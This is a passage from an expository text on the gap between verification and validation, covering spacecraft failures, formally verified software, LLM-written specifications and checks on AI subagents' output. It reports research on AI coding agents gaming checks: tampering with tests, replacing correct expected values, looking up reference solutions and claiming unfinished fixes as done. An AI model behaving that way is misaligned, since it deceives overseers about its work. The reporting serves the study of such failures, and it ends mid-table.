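It is uncertain whether this destroyed Mars Polar Lander, because the lander sent no data during its descent that could show the engines stopping. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found compelling evidence for an early shutdown but could not rule out other failures. It considered several plausible, including a landing site too rough for the design and the parachute coming down on the lander. There is strong evidence that the software would have stopped the engines, because engineers reproduced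 this behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres. The software still shows the gap between requirement and specification, since a lander using it would probably have crashed even if something else destroyed this one.

### Parts that work separately

The lander also shows how sound requirements can combine badly. Engineers wanted the software to read the sensors early because sudden jumps in a processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. But this meant the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. If it had started at 40 metres, the false signals would have been over. The board noted that this requirement and the altitude rule together left the software vulnerable to a brief false signal, since an engineer who knew only the altitude rule would have thought the false signals could do no harm.

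The pump's battery circuit is a simpler example. Suppose its specification requires it to keep the pump running for as long as possible when the mains fails, and its designers do this by halving the voltage to the loudspeaker, from two volts to one. The circuit meets its specification. The loudspeaker also meets its own, which requires 72 decibels at two volts but sets no requirement at one volt. Halving the voltage lowers the sound by 20 × log₁₀(2), or about 6 decibels, so the finished pump drops from 68 decibels to 62, below the 65 it needs. Both teams can truthfully record that their part passed verification, because neither part is faulty on its own. An engineer will find the problem only by measuring the alarm on the finished pump while it runs on its battery.

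Engineers can catch such a fault by verification if they test the assembled product under the right conditions, because the pump fails its specification on battery power. In that respect, the fault is easier to deal with than a false assumption about the ward. However, there are many combinations of conditions to test. The pump's specification does not say that the alarm must reach 65 decibels on battery power as well as on mains, so a tester in a hurry will measure it on whichever is convenient.

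Procedures can interact with equipment in the same way. At Warsaw, extra speed was a precaution against windshear, a slight bank was a response to a crosswind, and the condition on the shock absorbers protected against reverse thrust in the air. Each measure was reasonable, but they made one another less safe because the extra speed kept weight off the wheels, the bank kept it off one leg in particular, and the braking systems required weight on both. The crew also broke the tailwind limit, but the manual permitted the extra speed without giving pilots a way to calculate how much longer the landing would be.

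### Software errors on Voyager and Galileo

Single accidents show how a gap can open, but not how often each cause is responsible. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were classed as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

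Lutz looked for the origin of each error as well as the fault in the code. The safety-related errors came most often from requirements, typically because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed. The other main source was misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Mars Polar Lander had both problems six years later. Its software specification lacked a condition that the system needed, and its programmers did not know how the sensors behaved when the legs unfolded.

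The finding supports spending effort on requirements and on the boundaries between parts, rather than only on the code. But 209 errors from two spacecraft are limited evidence. Both were unusual machines that had to work for years without repair, and their software dates from the 1970s and 1980s. A team building a booking website uses different hardware, faces different consequences if the software fails, and probably makes a different mix of mistakes.

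Classifying errors also involves judgement. An investigator could attribute the lander's fault to coding, because a programmer left out one line; to requirements, because an engineer left out one clause; or to communication, because the sensor engineer missed a meeting. All three explanations are true, so the share of errors attributed to requirements depends partly on how far back the investigator looks. Lutz was looking for root causes, which favours attributing errors to earlier steps.

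The study's most important limit is that it includes only errors that testers found, so it provides little evidence about errors that testing missed. If testers and programmers share a false assumption, their tests will pass, and the error will not appear in the counts. Engineers on critical systems keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use, so the counts from Voyager and Galileo probably leave out some of the gaps that are hardest to find.

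## What mathematical proof settles and what it leaves open

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, while a tester can run the program on only some of them. In formal verification, someone writes the program and its specification in a logic, a language with exact rules for drawing conclusions, and a computer checks a proof that every run of the program satisfies the specification. No form of verification is stricter, so the record of formal verification is good evidence of how far improvements in verification can close the gap with validation.

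### A sorting program

Suppose a hospital wants a screen showing how many minutes of battery life each of a ward's pumps has left, lowest first, so that nurses know which one to plug in. Given 90, 15 and 40, the program should return 15, 40 and 90. A programmer writes the specification as a condition on the output:

for all positions i and j, if i < j then output[i] ≤ output[j]

The program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into the output just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The proof starts from the empty output, which is in order. If the output is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards, because everything before the new number is no larger and everything after it is larger. This argument, called induction, shows that the output is in order however many numbers the program inserts.

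Another programmer writes a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The computer accepts a proof for this program too, because an empty list has no two positions to compare and so cannot violate the condition. But the nurses see a blank screen while one pump has 15 minutes left.

The specification lacked a second condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input. This condition needs careful wording, because if two pumps each have 15 minutes left, a list with a single 15 contains the same values but leaves out a pump. The programmer has to require that each number appear as often in the output as in the input.

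With both conditions in place, a program that returns a blank screen cannot pass. But nobody has shown that the nurses want the pumps in this order, which is a question for validation. They might prefer to see a pump delivering a heart drug with 40 minutes left above one delivering salt water with 15.

Some tools, such as Dafny, search for the proof automatically. In others, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or a language model writes the proof and the machine checks each step. Either way, the tool checks the program against a formal specification, not against the original request. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 182 Dafny cases with deliberate mismatches between the formal specification and its English description. All 182 pass verification, as intended.

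### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification. On some processors they extended the proof to the machine code, so there they no longer have to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The developers also assume that any device able to write directly to memory behaves properly, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

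The developers' proof that secrets do not leak assumes that their model of the hardware includes every route by which information could escape. They know this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, and an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the routes in the model.

These assumptions are the K in Zave and Jackson's S, K ⊢ R. Writing them down lets a reviewer concentrate on a short list and a small amount of code instead of the whole kernel. But seL4's developers write that assumptions about the physical world "have to be validated by other means". Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

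### Where testers found bugs in verified software

Researchers have tested verified software to find out what the proofs missed. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that much of it translates programs correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ordinary compilers. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the compiled programs' outputs. The majority output served as the test oracle, so a compiler whose version gave a different output was probably wrong.

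Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. In CompCert they found six bugs that silently produced wrong machine code. All six were in the front end, which first reads the C program and which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor could not represent, but a later tool in the chain caught them. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

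Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, but it found some in the middle end of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only one tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of the bug reports.

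Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree even when messages get lost or machines crash. The rules for reaching agreement, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16.

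| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | None |
| Shim layer, the code connecting the proved program to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and crashed when it did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked crashes of the proving program, and then reported even a false statement as verified |
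| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

(One passage in the study mentions four bugs in verification tools, but the full list has three.)

The table's division between proved and unproved code is not exact. One of the 11 bugs in the shim layer was a stack overflow in a function generated from proved code. The function ran out of stack memory if one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

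The duplicate requests best show how a proof can miss a need. IronFleet's server discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If a client such as a pump controller asked for five millilitres of a drug and the network duplicated the message, such a server could order ten. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not rule this out but did not accept that it was a bug. They interpreted the promised consistency property differently and thought the application using the server could remove the duplicates. A proof could not settle that disagreement, because it concerned what users were entitled to expect.

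For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems that nobody had formally verified. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. The unverified systems had many more features and users, and the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, together with the CompCert results, the study is good evidence that proof works on the code it covers and that bugs tend to remain in the surrounding code and assumptions.

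Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocols' record to redundancy. A proved component can violate a proved property only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another, in the specification or the tools, that hides it. This protection is weaker if a language model writes the program, the specification and the proof from the same misreading of a request.

### When language models write the specification

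Language models have become much better at proving that programs meet their specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

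The specifications were less reliable. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample by hand and found that a few allowed trivial solutions, like the empty list in the sorting example. According to Amster and colleagues, the check found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the original task.

People also write faulty specifications. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems with model specifications that people wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents attempt the problems and argue their case whenever they thought one was impossible. The agents reported arguable errors in 80 of the 161 model specifications. The researchers reviewed these findings, and CLEVER's creators accepted them all after their own review. An earlier automatic check, which generated inputs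 and looked for violations, had flagged only 18 problems.

This changes how older CLEVER scores should be read. The benchmark accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to the human one, so a correct specification fails whenever the human one is wrong. In 13 further problems the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, and a specification also failed if it used a different meaning from the human one. The test can also accept a specification that no program could satisfy if the human one is unsatisfiable too, because the two are then equivalent.

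*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It checked the specifications by running them on examples instead of comparing them with reference answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote an acceptable specification for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51% to 58%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models may well do better.

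Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a much lower figure of 28% for the best model, on 164 problems in Rocq. To pass, a specification had to accept hundreds of correct examples, with a machine-checked proof for each. Even specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed this step only 30% of the time, so many failures probably happened because the model looking for proofs could not find one. A successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed search could mean either a bad specification or a weak prover, so the 28% is best read as a minimum.

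### Testing a specification

A specification can be too weak, so that faulty programs pass, or too strong, so that correct ones fail. Agarwal and colleagues define both in terms of input-output pairs. Let I be the set of pairs the person making the request would accept, and F the set the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if F = I. It is too weak if F contains a pair outside I, and too strong if I contains a pair outside F.

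Nobody can list all of I, so the researchers test F on examples. In one illustration, a program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the number's first position in the list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. Each example below exposes a different faulty specification.

| Example | Correct response | Faulty specification that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 as input | Accept | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
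| The list 3, 2, 3 as input | Reject, because it is not sorted | Checks only the length of the list |
| Looking for 24 in the first list, with the output −1 | Accept | Allows only positions in the list |
| Looking for 20 in the first list, with the output 3 | Reject, because 20 first appears at position 1 | Allows any position that holds a 20 |

The result depends on the examples. Codeforces lets competitors submit inputs meant to break one another's programs, and these inputs exposed faulty specifications that the site's official tests had missed. The measured success rate fell steadily as the researchers added more examples, so 77.8% is probably slightly too high. Examples of wrong outputs are especially easy to neglect. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a specification that accepts every correct example it was given but also allows a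 program to return −1 when the item is present.

Another way to find a weak specification is to check whether an incorrect program can satisfy it. Amster and colleagues describe a system called AlphaVerus that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each specification. The system includes this step because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to weaken the specification. Fonseca and colleagues used a tool that introduces faults into a working program and checks whether the result still passes verification. It rediscovered the IronFleet fault, but needed an average of about 8,000 attempts for one of the three functions they tried.

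When there are no examples, a developer can ask a second model whether the specification matches the request. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, a model used this way missed 26% of the faults that the examples caught. Amster and colleagues suspected that reading "sort a list" first makes a model more likely to interpret the specification as one for sorting. So in their tool, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request.

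On Dafny specifications, the tool caught 94.5% of the faulty ones and accepted 91.7% of the good ones. If a developer ran it on 1,000 specifications, 100 of them faulty, it would flag about 170, including about 75 good ones, and miss five or six faulty ones. That would help decide what a person should read first. But the researchers planted the faults or took them from another benchmark, and real misunderstandings may be subtler. The tool's advantage also shrank when better models did the judging. The strongest model they tried did about as well in a single step when given a list of harmless differences and common faults.

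Taking a vote among several models helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The person who made the request is a more independent check. Amster and colleagues mention tools that ask users to accept or reject parts of the translation, or an example on which two candidate specifications give different results. For the battery screen, a tool could show a nurse two pumps with 15 minutes left and ask whether the list should contain one entry or two. She can answer without reading any logic, and her answer rules out one candidate.

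This is requirements validation with well-chosen questions, but the tool only asks about points on which the candidates differ. If every candidate sorts by battery life and ignores the heart drug, the tool will never ask the nurse about it.

### Proofs about AI systems in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proof to control what AI systems do outside the computer. The design has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

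Suppose an AI system sets the rates of a hospital's infusion pumps. The world model could be a set of equations for how patients absorb and clear a drug. The safety specification could require the chance of an overdose to stay below one in a million. Before the system changes a rate, the verifier would have to prove from the equations that the new rate meets this limit.

The world model and the specification also need validation. If the equations assume healthy kidneys, a patient with kidney failure may clear the drug more slowly than the equations predict and receive an overdose, even though the proof is correct. If the specification only rules out overdoses, the system could satisfy it by stopping every pump. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about models, not the physical world. He also thinks the threats people worry about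 most are too complex to model and measure well enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and they treat building good models and specifications as open technical problems. They discuss world models ranging from simulators that nobody can inspect to ones that human experts can audit in full. A model can also include its own uncertainty. For example, the equations for the drug could cover a range of kidney function, and the verifier would then have to show that a rate is safe across the whole range. They also argue that the main alternatives are inadequate because testing a powerful system cannot provide a comparable guarantee.

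The reply is strongest for systems with a narrow task in a well-understood setting. Doctors can examine the equations for a single drug and compare them with blood tests, which is the kind of checking seL4's developers ask for. The reply is much weaker for an AI system that can write to anyone and run any program, because its world model would have to include how people respond. Nobody has such a model that experts could audit, and an error in it could be as hard to notice as the missing condition in IronFleet's specification.

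## Checking a subagent's output against its brief

An AI orchestrator usually briefs its subagents in ordinary prose and rarely gives them a formal specification, so whoever checks a subagent's output has to compare it with that prose. When the hospital manager asks whether nurses can hear the pump alarms, for example, the orchestrator might give part of the job to a subagent that writes code.

| Stage | Example | Where it comes from |
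|---|---|---|
| Need | Nurses notice when a pump stops | The hospital's staff and patients |
| Request | "Can nurses at the station hear the pump alarms?" | The manager, from the need |
| Plan | Find each alarm's loudness and distance from the station, calculate how loud it is there, and write a report | The orchestrator, from the request |
| Brief | Write a function that takes an alarm's level at one metre and a distance in metres, and returns the level at that distance in open air | The orchestrator, from the plan |
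| Output | The function | The subagent, from the brief |

Details can get lost at every stage. Here the orchestrator left the ward's doors out of the brief, so even a function that meets the brief perfectly will overestimate how loud the alarms are at the station. Comparing the output with the brief is verification, so it cannot reveal the missing doors.

Verification can still catch the subagent's own mistakes. Suppose the subagent misremembers the formula for sound in open air and subtracts 10 × log₁₀(d) decibels at d metres instead of 20 × log₁₀(d). For an alarm of 68 decibels at one metre, its function returns 58 at ten metres, when the right answer is 48. A test at ten metres would catch the mistake, but a test at one metre would miss it, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and both formulas give 68.

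### Fixed rules

The check that takes the least computation is a fixed rule that a program applies to the output. It either passes or fails the output, and the same output always gets the same result. For the alarm function, a rule could require valid Python code, two numbers as inputs and one number as the result. Such rules are useful because the orchestrator's next step would crash if the function returned a sentence. But the wrong function also passes, because 58 and 48 are both numbers.

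Other rules concern what the agent did before it finished. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) used such a rule in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, as part of a harness, the software that runs a language model as an agent by giving it tools and deciding when its work is done. The harness accepted a program only if the agent had executed some code and the latest execution had ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means no error occurred. The rule did not require the agent to submit the code it had executed. In 15 runs, an agent changed its program after testing it and submitted a wrong version without checking it again, and 14 of those runs used this harness.

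### Tests that someone else wrote

If the output is code, the orchestrator can compile it and run prewritten tests. Each test supplies an input and compares the result with an expected one. The wrong alarm function passes a test at one metre and fails one at ten, so whether it passes depends on the distances tested.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a repair to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory and send it to the screen in batches, and a "flush" function should send it immediately. One of Django's flush functions did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the screen's own flush has run at any point. An agent using one of Alibaba's Qwen models made the writing function flush every time but left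 the flush function broken. The test passed because the writes had triggered a flush, and the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush, nothing reached the screen. The repair also introduced an error that occurred whenever the output could accept text but had no flush of its own.

In another of these cases, an agent edited a Django function to use a name it had not imported. The test runner uses the same function to start up, so it crashed before reaching either of the requested tests. The right verdict was "unknown", but the agent claimed a fix, and an orchestrator that accepts anything short of a reported failure would have accepted the claim. Gao worked alone, used two fairly small models for the repairs and selected tasks suited to studying such effects, so the cases show that these mistakes happen but not how often.

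Tests also examine only the finished code, and an agent can cheat to pass them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) trained one of Alibaba's coding models by rewarding it for passing tests, then searched its logs for shortcuts, such as looking up the official solution or tampering with the tests. On three versions of SWE-bench, a collection of tasks in which models fix real bugs from GitHub projects, an average of 28.6% of attempts passed using a shortcut. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, this fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

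The same kind of monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements, so a shortcut it missed would count as honest work. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing logs and adding new patterns to the monitor. Hamdi and colleagues saw the same behaviour and had to isolate one of their harnesses after agents in early runs searched for the reference solutions.

### Tests the agent writes itself

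Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, so the tool writes both. They argue that the tests are then no longer independent evidence, and that the user also has to check whether the tests capture what she meant.

The experiments of Hamdi and colleagues support this argument. Their 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each task had a detailed written specification, much like a careful brief. Six models, working as agents, attempted every task five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,020 runs. The researchers compared each program's results with those of a reference program. Agents submitted 677 correct programs and 249 wrong ones. In the other 94 runs they submitted nothing, mostly because they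 had used up their budget.

About 27% of the submitted programs were wrong, and the agent had checked its work in some way in all 249 of those runs. The researchers had three language models classify how the checking had failed, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where the three disagreed. A run could fall into several categories.

| How the agent's checking failed | Runs (of 249) | Example |
|---|---|---|
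| Its tests left out relevant cases | 182 | It tested a program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Its checks were too general to show that the numbers were right | 175 | It relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that the method was correct |
| The program and the expected results shared a mistake | 71 | It misread a material property and calculated the expected results from the same misreading |
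| It changed the test or explained the result away | 30 | It replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| It changed the program after testing | 15 | The new version gave a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative |
| Its tests were too lenient | 11 | The allowed error was larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed |

The wrong alarm function could pass several of these checks. A subagent might test it only at one metre, or check only that alarms get quieter with distance, which is true of both formulas. If it calculates the expected results from the formula it misremembered, it will test the function at ten metres, expect 58 and get 58. Testing more distances would not help, because every expected value would contain the same mistake.

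A model that writes code well may still write poor tests. In a separate part of the study, 15 models wrote programs and tests without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the reference program and rejected the researchers' faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tests that did both, 82.6%.

An agent's test can pass even when the code hasn't been fixed. Gao examined five public attempts at bug fixes in which agents had written scripts that simulated parts of the real software. The scripts passed on both the original faulty code and the attempted fix, and two of the agents submitted their work after seeing their scripts pass. Running each script on the original code, where it should have failed, would have exposed the problem.

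Agents also test less often than a careful programmer would. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, studied seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Depending on the model, only 6% to 14% of file-editing steps were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

The researchers tried 13 ways of getting agents to check their own work on parts of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by human reviewers. Standing instructions to run and inspect the finished work raised the average success rate by 3.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting an agent's claim to have finished and telling it to continue raised success rates by up to about 6 points on each, but runs cost roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much.

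Agents that did more checking did not always check the right thing. One confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked that it had swapped in words the task did not allow. Another confirmed that its database query returned the right output but missed the requirement on speed. A third had a working solution but failed because it tested it by adding content to the files it was supposed to deliver and left that content there. All three lost sight of a requirement they could have checked, which is a reason to go through a brief line by line.

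### A second model as judge

An orchestrator can give the brief and the output to another model, the judge, which returns a score or a written list of faults. The judge may also get the subagent's log or a runnable copy of the work. It can assess things that are hard to turn into a test, such as whether a summary covers what the brief asked for, but its verdict may be wrong if it misreads the brief or doesn't check the work thoroughly.

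Zhang and colleagues tested this in the remaining four of their 17 designs. After an agent finished, a cheaper model started fresh with the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the designs it also had the agent's log. This critic could run its own checks but could not change the work. The agent then revised the work using the critic's findings. On Terminal-Bench, average success rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost rose by 13% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, average success rose by 3.9 to 6.6 points and cost rose by no more than 4%.

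In one run, an agent rewrote an old business program in Python, and the new program passed the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a case the agent had not tested, a transaction that took a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the old one omitted, which broke the required file format. The agent fixed this and passed the final grading.

The improvement was not uniform, and three of the seven models did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified under some critic designs. Even with the best of the four designs, about 35% of attempts on Terminal-Bench failed.

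Hamdi and colleagues separated the roles more strictly. One model wrote the program, while another wrote tests from the specification and decided when to submit. The tester could run the program but not read its source code. In one run, the first version agreed with a known exact solution to about eleven decimal places but failed seven of the tester's 15 tests. After two rounds of corrections, it passed the researchers' own evaluation and all 27 tests the tester had written by then.

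The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% with GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester. Working alone, the two models managed 68.8% and 79.4%, but without running any code, so some of the gain may come from being able to run it. The researchers call the result exploratory and want a comparison with single agents on equal budgets.

Language-model judges can also rank systems accurately while being unreliable on individual outputs. The Qwen team had language models judge web pages against a list of criteria, using the code and screenshots. The judges ranked eight page-writing models in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of the 15,698 comparisons between pages. Errors on single pages can average out over hundreds of tasks and leave the ranking intact, but an orchestrator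 deciding whether to accept one subagent's output has only one verdict to rely on.

When the same team had an agent judge whole software projects, the agent often read the code without running it. It also tested single functions in projects that could not start, and sometimes fixed a project's faults before scoring it or explained away failed tests. The team revised the agent's instructions to forbid this. The share of cases in which the agent picked the best of up to four versions, as measured by the project's original tests, rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth revision, which added more rules, lowered it to 59.6%.

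A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Gao asked two models to report what the records of 16 checks established. All 122 of their verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts about the check, and another 11 claimed more than the record supported. If a judge turns "passed at one metre" into "works at all distances" and the orchestrator repeats this in its report, the manager will be told something false even though the check was done correctly.

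### When the check itself is wrong

A test is somebody's version of the task and can misrepresent it, just as a brief can. The Qwen team encountered this when it built training tasks from GitHub. It took each task's instruction from a developer's report of a problem, and the tests from the change that solved it. The team confirmed that the tests failed on the old code and passed on the new, but a different correct solution might still fail them.

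The team therefore judged separately whether each instruction was clear enough for someone to do the task and whether the tests matched it. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions that no agent could read. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo.

The team found such tasks using a model that could explore the project, run commands and read the tests, and took a majority vote over three runs. They then compared the model's labels with those of human annotators. In the table, precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive labels that the model also gave.

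| What the judge had besides the task and its tests | Clear instruction: precision | Clear instruction: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Worked examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Worked examples and the official solution | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The judge was much better at recognising a clear instruction than at recognising tests that matched it. Even when it had the official solution, annotators considered the tests mismatched in about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it approved. Judging the tests is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what they check, and the differences can be subtle. An orchestrator that has written a clear brief therefore still can't assume that its tests are sound.

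Removing the tasks that the judge rejected improved the team's model on two of three SWE-bench versions and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more likely to be bad, so a task that looks very hard may just have a faulty test.

OpenAI found many tests that rejected correct solutions when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, OpenAI examined the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

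The 59.4% does not carry over to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected problems that models had failed, and tests that reject correct solutions cause failures. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, which are more likely among the problems that models pass. OpenAI had an interest in finding faulty tests, since the benchmark ranks its models and it could blame their failures on the tests, but Epoch AI now also rates the benchmark as flawed. Zhang and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified depend on tests from this set, so some of the failures they counted may have been correct solutions.

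### Users' replies as a check

A user who replies to an agent compares its work with what she wanted, even if nobody wrote that down properly. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next task. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% misunderstandings. If an orchestrator misunderstands a request and writes the misunderstanding into a brief, the user may notice an error that a check against the brief would miss.

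The team then trained a model on the sessions in two ways. The simpler method trained it to imitate all of the assistant's work. The other pushed it towards work users had approved and away from work they had rejected. The second method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on a private company benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Deleting the rejected work gave worse results than imitating everything, presumably because much of the work in rejected attempts was still competent.

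Replies are an imperfect check, though. A neutral reply may mean only that the user has not noticed a fault yet. Some complaints are unfair, so the team had its labelling model separately record whether each one was reasonable. Because users reply to the orchestrator's final answer, the orchestrator can't tell from "this is wrong" which subagent's output, or which of its own briefs, was at fault.

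## Checking a subagent's output against the original request

An orchestrator can change the user's question while writing the brief, and then even a subagent that answers the brief correctly returns the wrong answer. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether delegating web searches makes answers more accurate, describes one such case. An orchestrator running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to give the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but it briefed a subagent to find out when Lord Huron's song of the same name came out. The subagent returned 2015, which is correct for the song.

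A checker comparing this answer with the brief would accept it, much as the braking systems at Warsaw followed their rules correctly on a false assumption. Checking it against the request is harder, because 2015 is a plausible release year for something called *The Night We Met*. The checker would have to look up the title independently or notice the word "song" in the brief. The other titles in the request were books, which was a clue to what the user meant, but the subagent saw only its brief.

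### Accuracy with and without delegation

Stojanovska and colleagues tested four models from 2025: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each request asked for a few unrelated facts of one kind: the publication years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prizes, countries' economic growth rates, or the launch years of products that had won a design award. For each kind, one set of requests covered 2021 or earlier and another covered 2025 or 2026. The models could not have memorised the recent facts, which came after their knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends.

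Each model worked in four setups. In the first two, it answered from memory or searched the web as a single agent. In the other two, it acted as an orchestrator that had no web access but could send questions to subagents that did. Under forced delegation the orchestrator had to pass on every question, and under optional delegation it could answer those it thought it knew. The orchestrator and subagents always ran on the same model. The table shows the average share of facts the models got right.

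| Setup | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but lowered it on recent ones by about ten points. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use subagents as researchers, since a model most needs to look up recent facts.

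The averages hide large differences between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 got 89% right as a single agent and 35% under forced delegation. Its losses on growth rates, books and Nobel laureates account for about three-fifths of the average gap between a single agent and forced delegation on recent facts. The Qwen model, which often did poorly by itself, gained from forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons. The sets of recent facts were also small, totaling 92 requests. The study is good evidence that delegation can do serious damage, but it doesn't show how much to expect with other models.

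### Details that the orchestrator added

Another model compared the first brief for each book with the original request and listed whatever the orchestrator had added. Orchestrators often added the type of work, such as a novel, a film or a song. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 did this in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. The next table shows how often these additions were correct. For a single agent, which writes no briefs, the table covers its first web search instead.

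| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, recent books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, recent books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
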